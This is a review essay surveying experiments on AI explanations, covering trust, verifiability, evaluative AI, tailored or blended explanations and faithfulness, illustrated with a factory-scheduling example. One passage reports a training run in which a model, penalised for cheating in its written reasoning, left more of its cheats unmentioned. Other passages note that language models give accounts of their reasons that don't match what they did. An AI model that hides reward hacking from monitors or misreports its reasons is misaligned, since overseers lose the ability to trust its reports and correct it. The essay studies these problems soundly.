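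Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people can come to trust a decision that goes against their preferences. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and the system displayed them alongside the predicted level of support for the policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who explored the display still found the decisions more legitimate, had more trust, and felt they understood other people's perspectives better.

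This is closer to explaining the values behind a decision than to explaining a model, because the display showed what had led other people to their views. It suggests that an explanation doesn't have to appeal to the recipient's own values to earn trust. At the factory, the planner might accept a schedule that favours maintenance more readily after reading how a worn tool broke during a rushed changeover and injured somebody. However, the display combined personal stories with predicted support, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Vivid stories could also win support for a bad decision, and perceived legitimacy doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

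### More useful, but no more trusted

Explanations can also become more useful without making people trust a system more. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that helps programmers deal with security warnings. A program with fixed rules scans the code and raises the warnings, and a language model explains them. In the older version of the tool, the model saw only the warning and a short extract of the code. In the new version, it must consult the rule that produced the warning and search the rest of the project before it answers. Its explanation begins with a short summary and links to the path that unsafe data takes through the code.

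Twenty-four people, mostly software developers or people in other technical roles, used both versions. They had 15 minutes with each version to decide whether up to five warnings were real and to propose fixes.

| Measure | Older version | New version | Could chance explain the difference? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usability, out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | Unlikely (p = 0.011) |
| Proposed fixes that were correct | 19% | 41% | Possibly (p = 0.069) |
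| Correct verdicts on whether a warning was real | 46% | 53% | Easily (p = 0.59) |

On a five-point scale, participants rated the new version 0.67 points higher for telling them what to do next, the largest gain among the five questions about the explanations and interface. Trust in the tool's assessment rose by only 0.04 points. The 0.67-point gain narrowly missed statistical significance after Johnson and colleagues corrected for asking five questions. But it is consistent with participants' better fixes, which independent coders graded without knowing which version had been used. The result for verdicts is weak evidence either way, because participants had time to judge only about half of the warnings.

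Both versions explained the warnings, so the experiment can't show whether people trust an explained warning more than a bare one. The versions also differed in layout, content and how the model gathered information, and any of these could have produced the gains. Even so, the flat trust score is striking, because developers often link explanations to evidence hoping people will believe them more.

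The interviews suggest why that didn't happen. Participants based their trust on their own reading of the code, and valued the links for taking them to the right place quickly. Six said that following the data's path made them more confident in the verdict, but two said that the notes in the code made the work easier without making the assessment more believable. Twenty of the 24 wanted the developer to make the final judgement, some of them because scanners raise false alarms. This caution was justified, since five of the ten warnings in the experiment were false. A general increase in trust would have made participants more willing to accept the false warnings too, so an explanation that sent them to check the code may have served them better than one that convinced them.

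## Do these explanations help people reason and decide better?

The programmers who used the improved security tool could follow a link to check whether a warning was real. A heatmap might help factory inspectors in the same way if it marks a spot they can look at. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Their study is the strongest evidence so far that explanations can improve decisions on a factory floor.

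Workers had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 circuit boards from photographs. Of these boards, 28 had a defect, such as a missing component. For each board, workers saw a picture of a faultless one for comparison and an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. They were told that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the system could make mistakes. About half of the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. The final sample of 48 workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average, made 9,600 assessments.

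In a parallel experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had one. They too received either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap.

Senoner and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of good circuit boards that a worker approved and the share of defective boards that the worker rejected. They chose this measure because a worker who approved every board would have been right 86 per cent of the time, but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

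| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

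Heatmaps raised the workers' balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the radiologists' by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3), without slowing either group down.

The AI system scored 95.6 per cent in the factory task on its own, and workers who saw only its score would have done better by always following it. Its published success rates imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards, with two missed defects and three false alarms. On the same figures, an average worker made about 13 mistakes with the score alone and about three with the heatmap. Nearly all of that improvement came from workers no longer overruling correct advice. Workers with the heatmap also overruled more of the system's errors, 96.9 per cent compared with 86.4, but this increase is based on five photographs and prevented about half a mistake per worker.

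Still, nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps scored higher than the AI system, so they did more than follow its answers. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it is unknown how the workers would have done on their own. They also weren't told how accurate the system was. If they had known, those without heatmaps might have overruled it less.

The radiologists' heatmaps made them agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their overall accuracy because the AI was right about most of the X-rays, but they overruled slightly fewer of its errors, which matters to a hospital that relies on them to catch its mistakes. This drop may be due to chance, since it also rests on about five images per person. It would make sense, though, if marked spots are harder to judge on an X-ray. A worker can compare the marked part of a circuit board with the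 faultless one and see that a component is missing, while a radiologist who looks at a marked shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

The explanation that helped, a heatmap, was technical. It didn't need to mention Siemens' goals because everybody agreed that defective boards should be rejected. This counts against the idea that factory workers can only use explanations stated in terms of goals, but it isn't evidence that they benefit from understanding the model. A worker who finds a gap where a component should be doesn't need to know how the system found it, and the gap would be there even if the heatmap misrepresented what the system had used.

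Senoner and colleagues stress that the heatmap added no information from the AI, since both groups saw the same scores. But the location it marked was new to the workers, and useful because they had only about ten seconds per board. A plain arrow might have worked as well. People recruited online with no experience of the job also gained 6.3 points from the heatmaps, which fits the idea that the heatmaps mainly showed people where to look. Senoner and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one kind of task and one kind of explanation, and that defects were more common in the study than in ordinary work.

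### Explanations that let people check the advice

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the advice. This general hypothesis would account for the Siemens result. In their clearest example, an AI system answers that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, people must either believe it or solve the maze themselves. If the system also highlights a route, they can trace it in seconds and need to work on the maze themselves only if the route runs into a wall. By contrast, a chart of the features that raised a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending gives a judge no way to check whether the defendant will reoffend.

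To support the hypothesis, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed checking. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people and AI also did better together when people saw just the AI's recommendation and confidence score. This neat pattern calls for some caution, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were published, and five successes aren't many.

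Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind, although it matters for debugging. That seems too strong for the factory's late-order predictor. A planner can't verify a forecast in advance, but would have good reason to ignore the forecast if a faithful chart showed "updated on a Friday" at the top. Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an obviously bad reason like this, but regard that as the best that feature charts can offer.

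The planner can only partly check a recommended schedule. The planner can confirm that schedule B doesn't book a machine twice, and can use the table of late hours and changeovers to confirm that B scores better than A under the plant's weights. But there is no way to confirm on Monday that B will run only two hours late on Friday, and showing that a schedule is workable doesn't prove that no better one exists.

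Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that similar explanations can help with one task and not with another. They began with visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a follow-up with 100 people, no kind of explanation significantly improved results over the AI's answer alone.

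The results differed for logic questions from an American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with an AI system that was right about six of them.

| What people saw beside the AI's answer | Accuracy | Correct AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Its probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
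| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more of its correct answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. A general rise in trust couldn't have explained both changes. These readers were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60 per cent of the time, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

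A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers can check a verbal argument step by step more easily than a description of a visual pattern. But the experts also wrote verbal arguments about the same kind of question, and theirs helped much less. Whether people can check an answer must therefore depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the subject. Each group had 20 people, so the figures could change a good deal in a larger study.

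### Evidence instead of a recommendation

If the benefit comes from checking, a system could leave out the recommendation and supply only the means to check. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this proposal "evaluative AI". The system may filter out unlikely options, but the user chooses which of the rest to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. The aim is to stop people from fixating on the machine's first suggestion. The factory's screen would list four fewer late hours in favour of schedule B and three extra changeovers against it, then do the same for A, without recommending either. This format works with both kinds of explanation, because the evidence could relate to the user's goals, as it does here, or be a list of influential inputs.

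In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version that calculates the "weight of evidence" of each input. For a hypothesis *h* and an input value *x*, the weight is log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)], which compares how common the value is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose parts arrived late for 60 per cent of the orders that shipped late and for 20 per cent of the others. Late parts then have a weight of log 3, about 1.1, in favour of the hypothesis "this order will ship late". A negative weight would count against that hypothesis.

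In the experiment, 302 people without special expertise estimated the probabilities that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Le and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

| Measure | Recommendation, with evidence on it | Evidence on the recommended option, recommendation hidden | Evidence on all three options |
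| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People made the best judgements when they saw evidence on all three options, and they took no longer. They agreed with wrong predictions much less often, but rejected correct ones slightly more often. However, Le and colleagues had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any method that makes people rely on it less. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate model, the ordinary recommendation would lead to fewer of these two mistakes than the evidence would, once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The evidence could also mislead people. For one expensive house, it pointed firmly to a medium price, and all the participants chose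 medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports less encouraging results. In a preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age and education. Some had no help, while others saw the AI's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. A fifth group could open the evidence with two buttons, as Miller's proposal suggests, and had the worst average Brier score, 0.230 against 0.200 for people working alone. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that no kind of help clearly improved the estimates.

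One reason may be that the model's Brier score, 0.178, was only a little better than the unaided participants'. The evidence also came from SHAP, and many people skipped some of it. Of the 91 people with buttons, 57 opened both sides in every round.

Afterwards, everyone described how they had reached their estimates. People working alone mentioned three of the individual's characteristics on average, while people with any kind of AI help mentioned two or fewer. Kornowicz suggests that those with help may have left some of the thinking to the AI, even when it gave them evidence but no recommendation. They may also have mentioned fewer characteristics because they wrote about the AI instead.

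### Explanations that people barely read

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found by accident that people may pay little attention to explanations. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. To catch people who weren't trying, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

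Most of them don't seem to have been careless. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those made in more than 20 seconds, probably because people decided quickly when the case was easy. A planner who already prefers schedule B also has little reason to read why the optimiser recommends it.

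The results were more worrying when the AI disagreed with people. Those who had no experience with AI and read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 73 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so the text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. People with AI experience did better with the same kind of text, switching 51 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. Spillner and colleagues didn't test these subgroup figures statistically, so they are only suggestive. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions, largely when the predictions were wrong, and that accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

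People read more when the material helps them settle the question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 208 participants could open two documents with evidence about each claim. Of these participants, 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim they assessed, and three opened neither. They found the documents useful more often than anything else on the screen, whichever kind of explanation came with the AI's verdict. They followed the AI's advice 73 per cent of the time when it was correct and 36 per cent of the time when it was incorrect.

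This suggests that planners at the factory should be able to open the records a warning is based on with one click. They could then see from the supplier's delivery note that the parts had already arrived, and dismiss a false alarm caused by the Friday rule without reading a chart.

### Working with weights, rules and counterfactuals

People who do study an explanation rarely use all of it. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while they used two kinds of explanation to predict an AI's verdict. One was a list of weights, which the reader multiplies by the input values and adds up, and the other was a small decision tree. With weights, some students did rough arithmetic on the few largest items, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only which way each input pushed the verdict. With the tree, students followed the branches from the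 top. When asked to change one input to flip the verdict, some just repeated a change they had made before.

The researchers then gave similar tasks to 340 other people, using data on wines and mushrooms. Participants sometimes had the explanation in front of them and sometimes had to work from memory.

| Predicting the AI's verdict | Explanation in view | From memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree, mushrooms | 78.7% | 63.9% |
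| Tree, wines | 74.8% | 63.9% |

People who had learned weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. For mushrooms, they were less accurate than people with a tree in view (65.6 against 78.7 per cent), perhaps because the mushroom data had more complicated patterns that suited a tree. For wines, they scored 72.3 per cent from memory, higher than the tree group working from memory. They were also better at flipping a wine verdict, but still succeeded less than half the time (43.6 per cent, against 26.8 per cent for the tree group).

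Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of memory and effort to these answers. They estimated that people with trees reused an earlier change in about 43 per cent of the flipping tasks, which was quick but usually the least accurate approach. Nobody observed this reuse directly, so the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

A plant that explains its predictor once, in a training session, might therefore do better with a short list of the main factors. If it uses a decision tree instead, operators should be able to see the tree while they work. But the participants only had to predict what the AI would do, not judge whether it was right. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check and couldn't take part, so the results describe people who understood the format.

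A counterfactual explanation tells people a change that would flip the result, so they don't have to find one themselves. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared point and interval counterfactuals with feature importance in a house-price task with 236 people. In the factory, a point counterfactual would name one delivery date, such as Tuesday, that would have made the optimiser recommend schedule A, while an interval counterfactual would give a range, such as any time from Monday morning to Wednesday noon.

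Intervals were the only type of explanation that helped people estimate prices significantly better than seeing the AI's prediction without an explanation. According to the abstract, intervals were clearly superior to the other types, but the differences between the types weren't significant. People who saw feature importance or point counterfactuals also made better estimates, though not significantly, and a larger study might find that all three types help about equally. None of them made people better at predicting the AI's estimate for a new house.

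People who saw intervals were also more willing to let the AI decide, which generally helped because the AI was more accurate than they were. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. A range still seems worth trying for the planner, because it shows how much the delivery date could slip before the recommendation changed.

### Recognising a system's goal

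Weights, rules and counterfactuals all describe how inputs relate to outputs. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could work out a program's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. They trained four programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. One hundred people saw explanations of the programs' decisions and chose from the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

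| Explanation | Correct goal identified |
| --- | --- |
| Video of the program playing on from a similar position | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% |
| Heatmap of what influenced its next move | 22.5% |

Only the video generally helped people identify a program's goal. The reward forecast helped them spot the program that was trying to lose a life, because it was the only one with negative rewards, but barely helped with the other three. With heatmaps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People were often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. With descriptions of the next move, people were less likely to be right when they were more confident.

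So a planner probably can't work out an optimiser's goal from a heatmap or a single decision. This is a reason to state the goal openly, but the test didn't show that stating it improves decisions. None of the explanations named the goal, because that would have given away the answer. The success of the videos suggests that reviewing past recommendations might also help. A planner who looked through a month of them might notice that the optimiser always put the delivery date first, however many changeovers that took.

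### No direct comparison in a factory

No experiment appears to have tested whether goal-based or model-internal explanations lead to better decisions in a factory. The Siemens experiment compared a technical explanation with no explanation, in a job where the goal was always clear.

The closest comparisons come from games and simulated robots. Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars and heatmaps, and only the bars had a statistically significant advantage. The heatmaps' advantage could have been chance (*p* = 0.086). But they scored people's descriptions of the program, not decisions made with its help. Sukkerd and colleagues came closer to a real decision with their robot routes. They tested whether explaining the trade-offs helped, but didn't compare this with a feature chart. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) compared explanations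 that name the subgoal behind a recommended action with ones that give a chain of causes. It measured the cost of people's plans in two games. In a separate test with 20 people, participants preferred the subgoal explanations more often.

A manufacturer could run the missing experiment with its own planners. All of them would see the same recommended schedules, most of them sound. Some schedules would rest on a faulty forecast, like one produced by the Friday rule, and others on an outdated priority, such as a deadline that the customer had relaxed. One group would get a feature chart, another a table of trade-offs, a third both and a fourth neither. If verifiability is what matters, the chart should help planners reject the faulty forecasts and the table should help them reject the outdated priorities. If an explanation only made planners more agreeable, they would accept more schedules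 of every kind. The team that Heider and colleagues surveyed had only 11 planners, so several plants would probably need to take part.

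## Can an explanation fitted to its user stay true to the system?

A table of trade-offs can help the planner catch an outdated priority only if the optimiser used the figures in it. The most serious worry about stakeholder-oriented explanations is that reasons chosen to suit the listener may not be the ones that produced the decision.

### Optimisers, learned models and language models

The worry is smallest for an optimiser, because its decision rule is the set of objectives that people gave it. An explanation that cites late hours and changeovers is both goal-based and faithful, because the program compared those quantities. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) relies on a similar property to match patients with clinical trials. A solver, a program that works through formal conditions, derives whether a patient is eligible, whereas a language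 model could simply assert it. The solver also supplies a trace of the derivation, the assumptions behind it and the "pivotal conditions", which would reverse the decision if they changed. Staff can inspect all of these, override an assumption and run the case again.

An explanation that cites an optimiser's real goals can still mislead. Suppose schedule A needs a machine that maintenance has booked for Thursday. The optimiser would then have to recommend B, even if lateness barely affected the score. B would still protect the promised date, and punctuality would still be part of the score, but the optimiser would have chosen B because of the booking. A list of pivotal conditions would include the booking.

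A learned model has no written goal that an explanation can cite. Its developers may have written a reward, as the developers of the appliance maker's scheduler did, but the reward only guided training. Suppose a plant trains a scheduling agent on records in which nearly every urgent order came from its biggest customer. An agent that favours urgent orders would earn almost the same reward as one that favours that customer. The explanation "It puts urgent orders first" would fit all the records but could be wrong the first time a small customer placed an urgent order. Anyone who states a goal for such an agent has inferred it, and should test it in a situation where the rival goals lead to different choices.

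Language models can describe their own reasons in whatever terms the reader prefers, but the description may not match what the models did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheating-related words became 61 per cent rarer, while the share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A plant can check a language model's summary of SHAP values against the values themselves, but it has no comparable record of the language model's own reasons.

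Readers may not notice when an explanation isn't true to the system. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles with help from a language model, and the model's explanations made them more confident even when its label differed from the reference label.

### Explanations blended with the user's own criteria

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, measured the effects of making an explanation fit the user more closely and the system less. Their 167 participants worked on three kinds of prediction: whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and whether someone would like to see a date again.

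Participants first made decisions without AI, and the researchers used these to estimate each person's decision criteria. The main part had 50 cases. In each one, the participant made a first choice, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers never altered the predictions, but they blended the explanations according to this formula:

*v*<sub>aligned</sub> = *α* *v*<sub>user</sub> + (1 − *α*) *v*<sub>AI</sub>

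Here *v*<sub>AI</sub> is the AI's criteria, *v*<sub>user</sub> is the participant's, and *α* sets the mixture. The explanation followed the AI's criteria when *α* was 0 and the participant's when it was 1. *α* took five values, with ten cases at each. Participants learned about the blending only afterwards.

In an invented example, the AI's estimate of someone's income depends mostly on working hours, while the participant thinks education matters more.

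| *α* | Weight shown for hours | Weight shown for education |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the AI's criteria) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 1 (the participant's criteria) | 0.10 | 0.70 |

From 0.5 onwards, the explanation puts the two factors in the wrong order. It still looks plausible, especially to this participant.

In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often once *α* reached 0.75. Agreement also increased significantly in the dating task, where it began to rise at 0.25. In the reoffending task, agreement didn't change significantly, but participants trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with it, especially at 0.75 and above. Yang and colleagues also found that blending made people "more uniformly susceptible", so differences between individuals offered less protection. If two planners at a plant check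 a schedule independently, and each gets an explanation that fits their own views, the second check may therefore be less useful than it seems.

Agreeing more with the AI does no harm when it is right, but the blended explanations gave participants no better evidence of whether it was. At *α* = 1, the explanations only repeated the participant's own criteria. The reoffending results are mildly reassuring about decisions in serious cases, but a judge who trusts a system more without good reason may check it less next time.

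After the researchers revealed the blending, 71.8 per cent of participants objected to it in high-stakes settings. In those settings, 95.2 per cent thought disclosure was necessary and 64.7 per cent thought it should be mandatory. Participants were more willing to accept blending in subjective matters such as dating, but they still expected to be told.

### Showing only the reasons that people find relevant

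A more defensible way to tailor an explanation is to choose which of the model's real reasons to emphasise. People do this whenever they explain something. Someone describing a car crash will mention the sudden lane change but not that the car was moving at an ordinary motorway speed. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to make AI explanations selective in the same way.

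Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model. A feature attribution method called LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour on texts similar to the review, highlighted the ten words that counted most. The researchers learned which words people considered relevant by asking participants to go through ten sample reviews and either name important words or agree and disagree with the highlighted ones. A small second model generalised from these answers to new reviews, where it greyed out highlighted words that people would probably call irrelevant, such as "this" and "movie".

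In the second of two experiments, with 161 people, the selection came from the earlier participants' answers. Some groups judged reviews drawn at random, and the AI was set up to be wrong on half of them.

| Random reviews | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right (implied by the other figures) | 93.6% | 95.1% |

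People followed fewer wrong predictions without rejecting more correct ones, so selection should still help when the AI is more accurate. The model was right about 85 per cent of the time on its full test set. If people behaved the same way with the model at that accuracy, selection would add about three percentage points to their own accuracy instead of seven.

Selection didn't always improve accuracy. In the first experiment, all 118 participants judged the same 20 reviews, and selection made no significant difference to their accuracy. Many of their mistakes came from two reviews. Groups who saw the same fixed set in the second experiment didn't improve significantly either. People who had given their own input found the AI more useful but the whole exercise more demanding. Those who saw a selection based on other people's input reported neither effect, so giving input probably mattered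 more for perceived usefulness than the selection itself.

Lai and colleagues suggest that greying out words helped because it removed many of the model's bad reasons. When the AI was wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent. But a developer needs to see those bad reasons. A model that treats "this" as a sign of a negative review has a fault, and greying out the word plays it down. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the model higher, though the researchers didn't test it.

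This kind of selection could hide the Friday rule. If a plant asks planners which inputs matter for late orders, they will probably choose the delivery and the queue, and dismiss the day a clerk last updated the record. The software would then grey out the one input that reveals the fault. Lai and colleagues recognise this tension between selection and faithfulness, and greyed words out instead of deleting them so that people could still see what the model had used. For debugging, they propose using the same framework to emphasise the reasons people find abnormal, which would put the Friday update at the top of the engineer's screen.

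### Good technical scores and unhelpful charts

Staying close to the model doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in what they substitute for an "unknown" input. One uses zero, another the average, and others draw values from past cases in various ways. The same prediction from the same model can therefore produce different bar charts.

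Thirty-seven participants carried out 3,735 reviews of cases involving card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Only five of them were professional fraud analysts, although the abstract emphasises professional analysts. Participants saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four most important inputs and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

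The researchers also ran technical tests like those for heatmaps, removing or restoring inputs in order of importance. The table compares four of the versions. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.52 means the odds were 52 per cent higher.

| What replaces an unknown input | Technical results | Odds of being called clear, against the average | Odds of higher confidence, against no explanation |
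| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | Best deletion score | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Values from past cases with a chosen range of model outputs | Best insertion score, and the most concentrated on a few inputs | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Values drawn separately for each input from past data | Joint lowest insertion score | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from past cases similar to this one | The least concentrated on a few inputs | 1.23 | 1.58 |

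The two versions with the best technical scores were among the most confusing, and the clearest had one of the lowest insertion scores. Across all the reviews, none of the standard technical measures predicted greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on fewer inputs were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

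No version reliably improved accuracy, so the audit couldn't show which technical measure predicts better decisions. It also couldn't rule out a worthwhile improvement. Given the published standard error, the odds of a correct decision with the clearest version could be about 0.8 to 1.7 times the odds without an explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy creates a risk of automation bias, the habit of following a machine uncritically. To produce charts quickly, they trained neural networks to approximate each version of the Shapley value. The two versions that raised confidence most had the least accurate approximations. On average, their top-ranked input matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63 and 53 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the version that uses zero. Some participants may therefore have gained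 confidence from a chart with the wrong input at the top.

They recommend using technical measures to debug explanations and separate user studies to find out whether the explanations help. But the technical measures can contradict each other, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs an explanation cites and checks how much of the model's score remains. Another, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and checks how far the score falls.

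Suppose the factory's predictor puts an order's risk at 0.90 because of a late delivery, a long queue and a staff shortage. One explanation cites only the late delivery, and another only the long queue.

| Cited input | Risk with only this input | Risk without this input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late delivery | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Long queue | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The delivery scores higher on sufficiency because it produces more of the risk by itself. The queue scores higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the risk more, perhaps because a queue does the most damage when staff are short. Both results are valid because the tests measure different things, so the plant has to decide whether to claim that the delivery was enough to cause concern or that the warning depended on the queue.

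The choice has legal consequences in the United States, where a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues argue that those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision, but that this requirement doesn't settle which test to use to pick them. That choice has to be justified by the notice's purpose, its form and the rules on its content. In a procedure proposed by a US bank, they found that these considerations justified some choices and left others open. A lender that chose its test after seeing the results could pick whichever reasons were hardest to contest.

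### Layers, disclosure and tests of prediction

One remedy is to layer explanations, with a short statement for the planner on top and a full technical record underneath. This is attractive because, as *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* notes, detailed explanations can be accurate and comprehensive but risk overwhelming people.

However, access to more information doesn't guarantee understanding, as *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out about interactive explanations. Many people won't open the lower layers at all, given how little time participants in the student drop-out experiment spent on explanations already on the screen. The record therefore protects the planner mainly by letting somebody else check the statement on top. The top layer should also show any input that has a large effect, even one the planner once marked as irrelevant.

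Disclosing the tailoring is easier, and Yang and colleagues' participants clearly wanted it. But they learned about the blending only after making their decisions, so the experiment can't show whether an earlier notice would have made them harder to steer. A general notice such as "adapted to your preferences" wouldn't help users identify which part to doubt. Listing everything an explanation leaves out is impractical, and *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* warns that it could overwhelm users. A specific warning seems more promising, such as "This chart shows three of 40 inputs. One that isn't shown had a larger effect than any of these."

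Telling readers that a chart has been adjusted for them works better when it leaves out some inputs than when it blends the AI's weights with their own opinions. Readers who know that inputs are missing can ask for the rest, but knowing that the weights are blended doesn't tell them what the AI's weights are. For serious decisions, it would be better not to blend them.

The most demanding remedy is to test whether an explanation predicts what the system will do. In the invented income example, someone who reads the explanation at *α* = 0.75 would expect a change in education to affect the AI's estimate more than a similar change in working hours. Running the model with each change would show the opposite. A plant could test its own explanations by asking staff to predict, with and without the explanation, how the system will respond to altered cases, and then running those cases.

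Someone can predict a system correctly and still make poor decisions with it, so the plant also needs to know how much an explanation could improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating, before testing the explanation on people, the largest improvement somebody could achieve by making the best use of its information. If that maximum is small, rewording the explanation won't help much. If it is large and people's decisions still don't improve, the plant should look at how it presents the explanation or how people use it.

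The choice of test cases matters as much as the score. "Late parts raise the risk" would correctly predict the factory model's output on most orders but would not reveal the Friday rule. The test has to include unusual cases, such as a punctual order that a clerk updated on a Friday. A test of the agent that seems to favour urgent orders should include an urgent order from a small customer.

The same approach can expose a language model's false account of its reasons. If a chatbot tells the planner that it ranked a supplier last because of late deliveries, an engineer can submit the same supplier with a perfect delivery record. If the supplier still comes last, either late deliveries had nothing to do with the ranking, or another fault was enough by itself and the chatbot left out something important.
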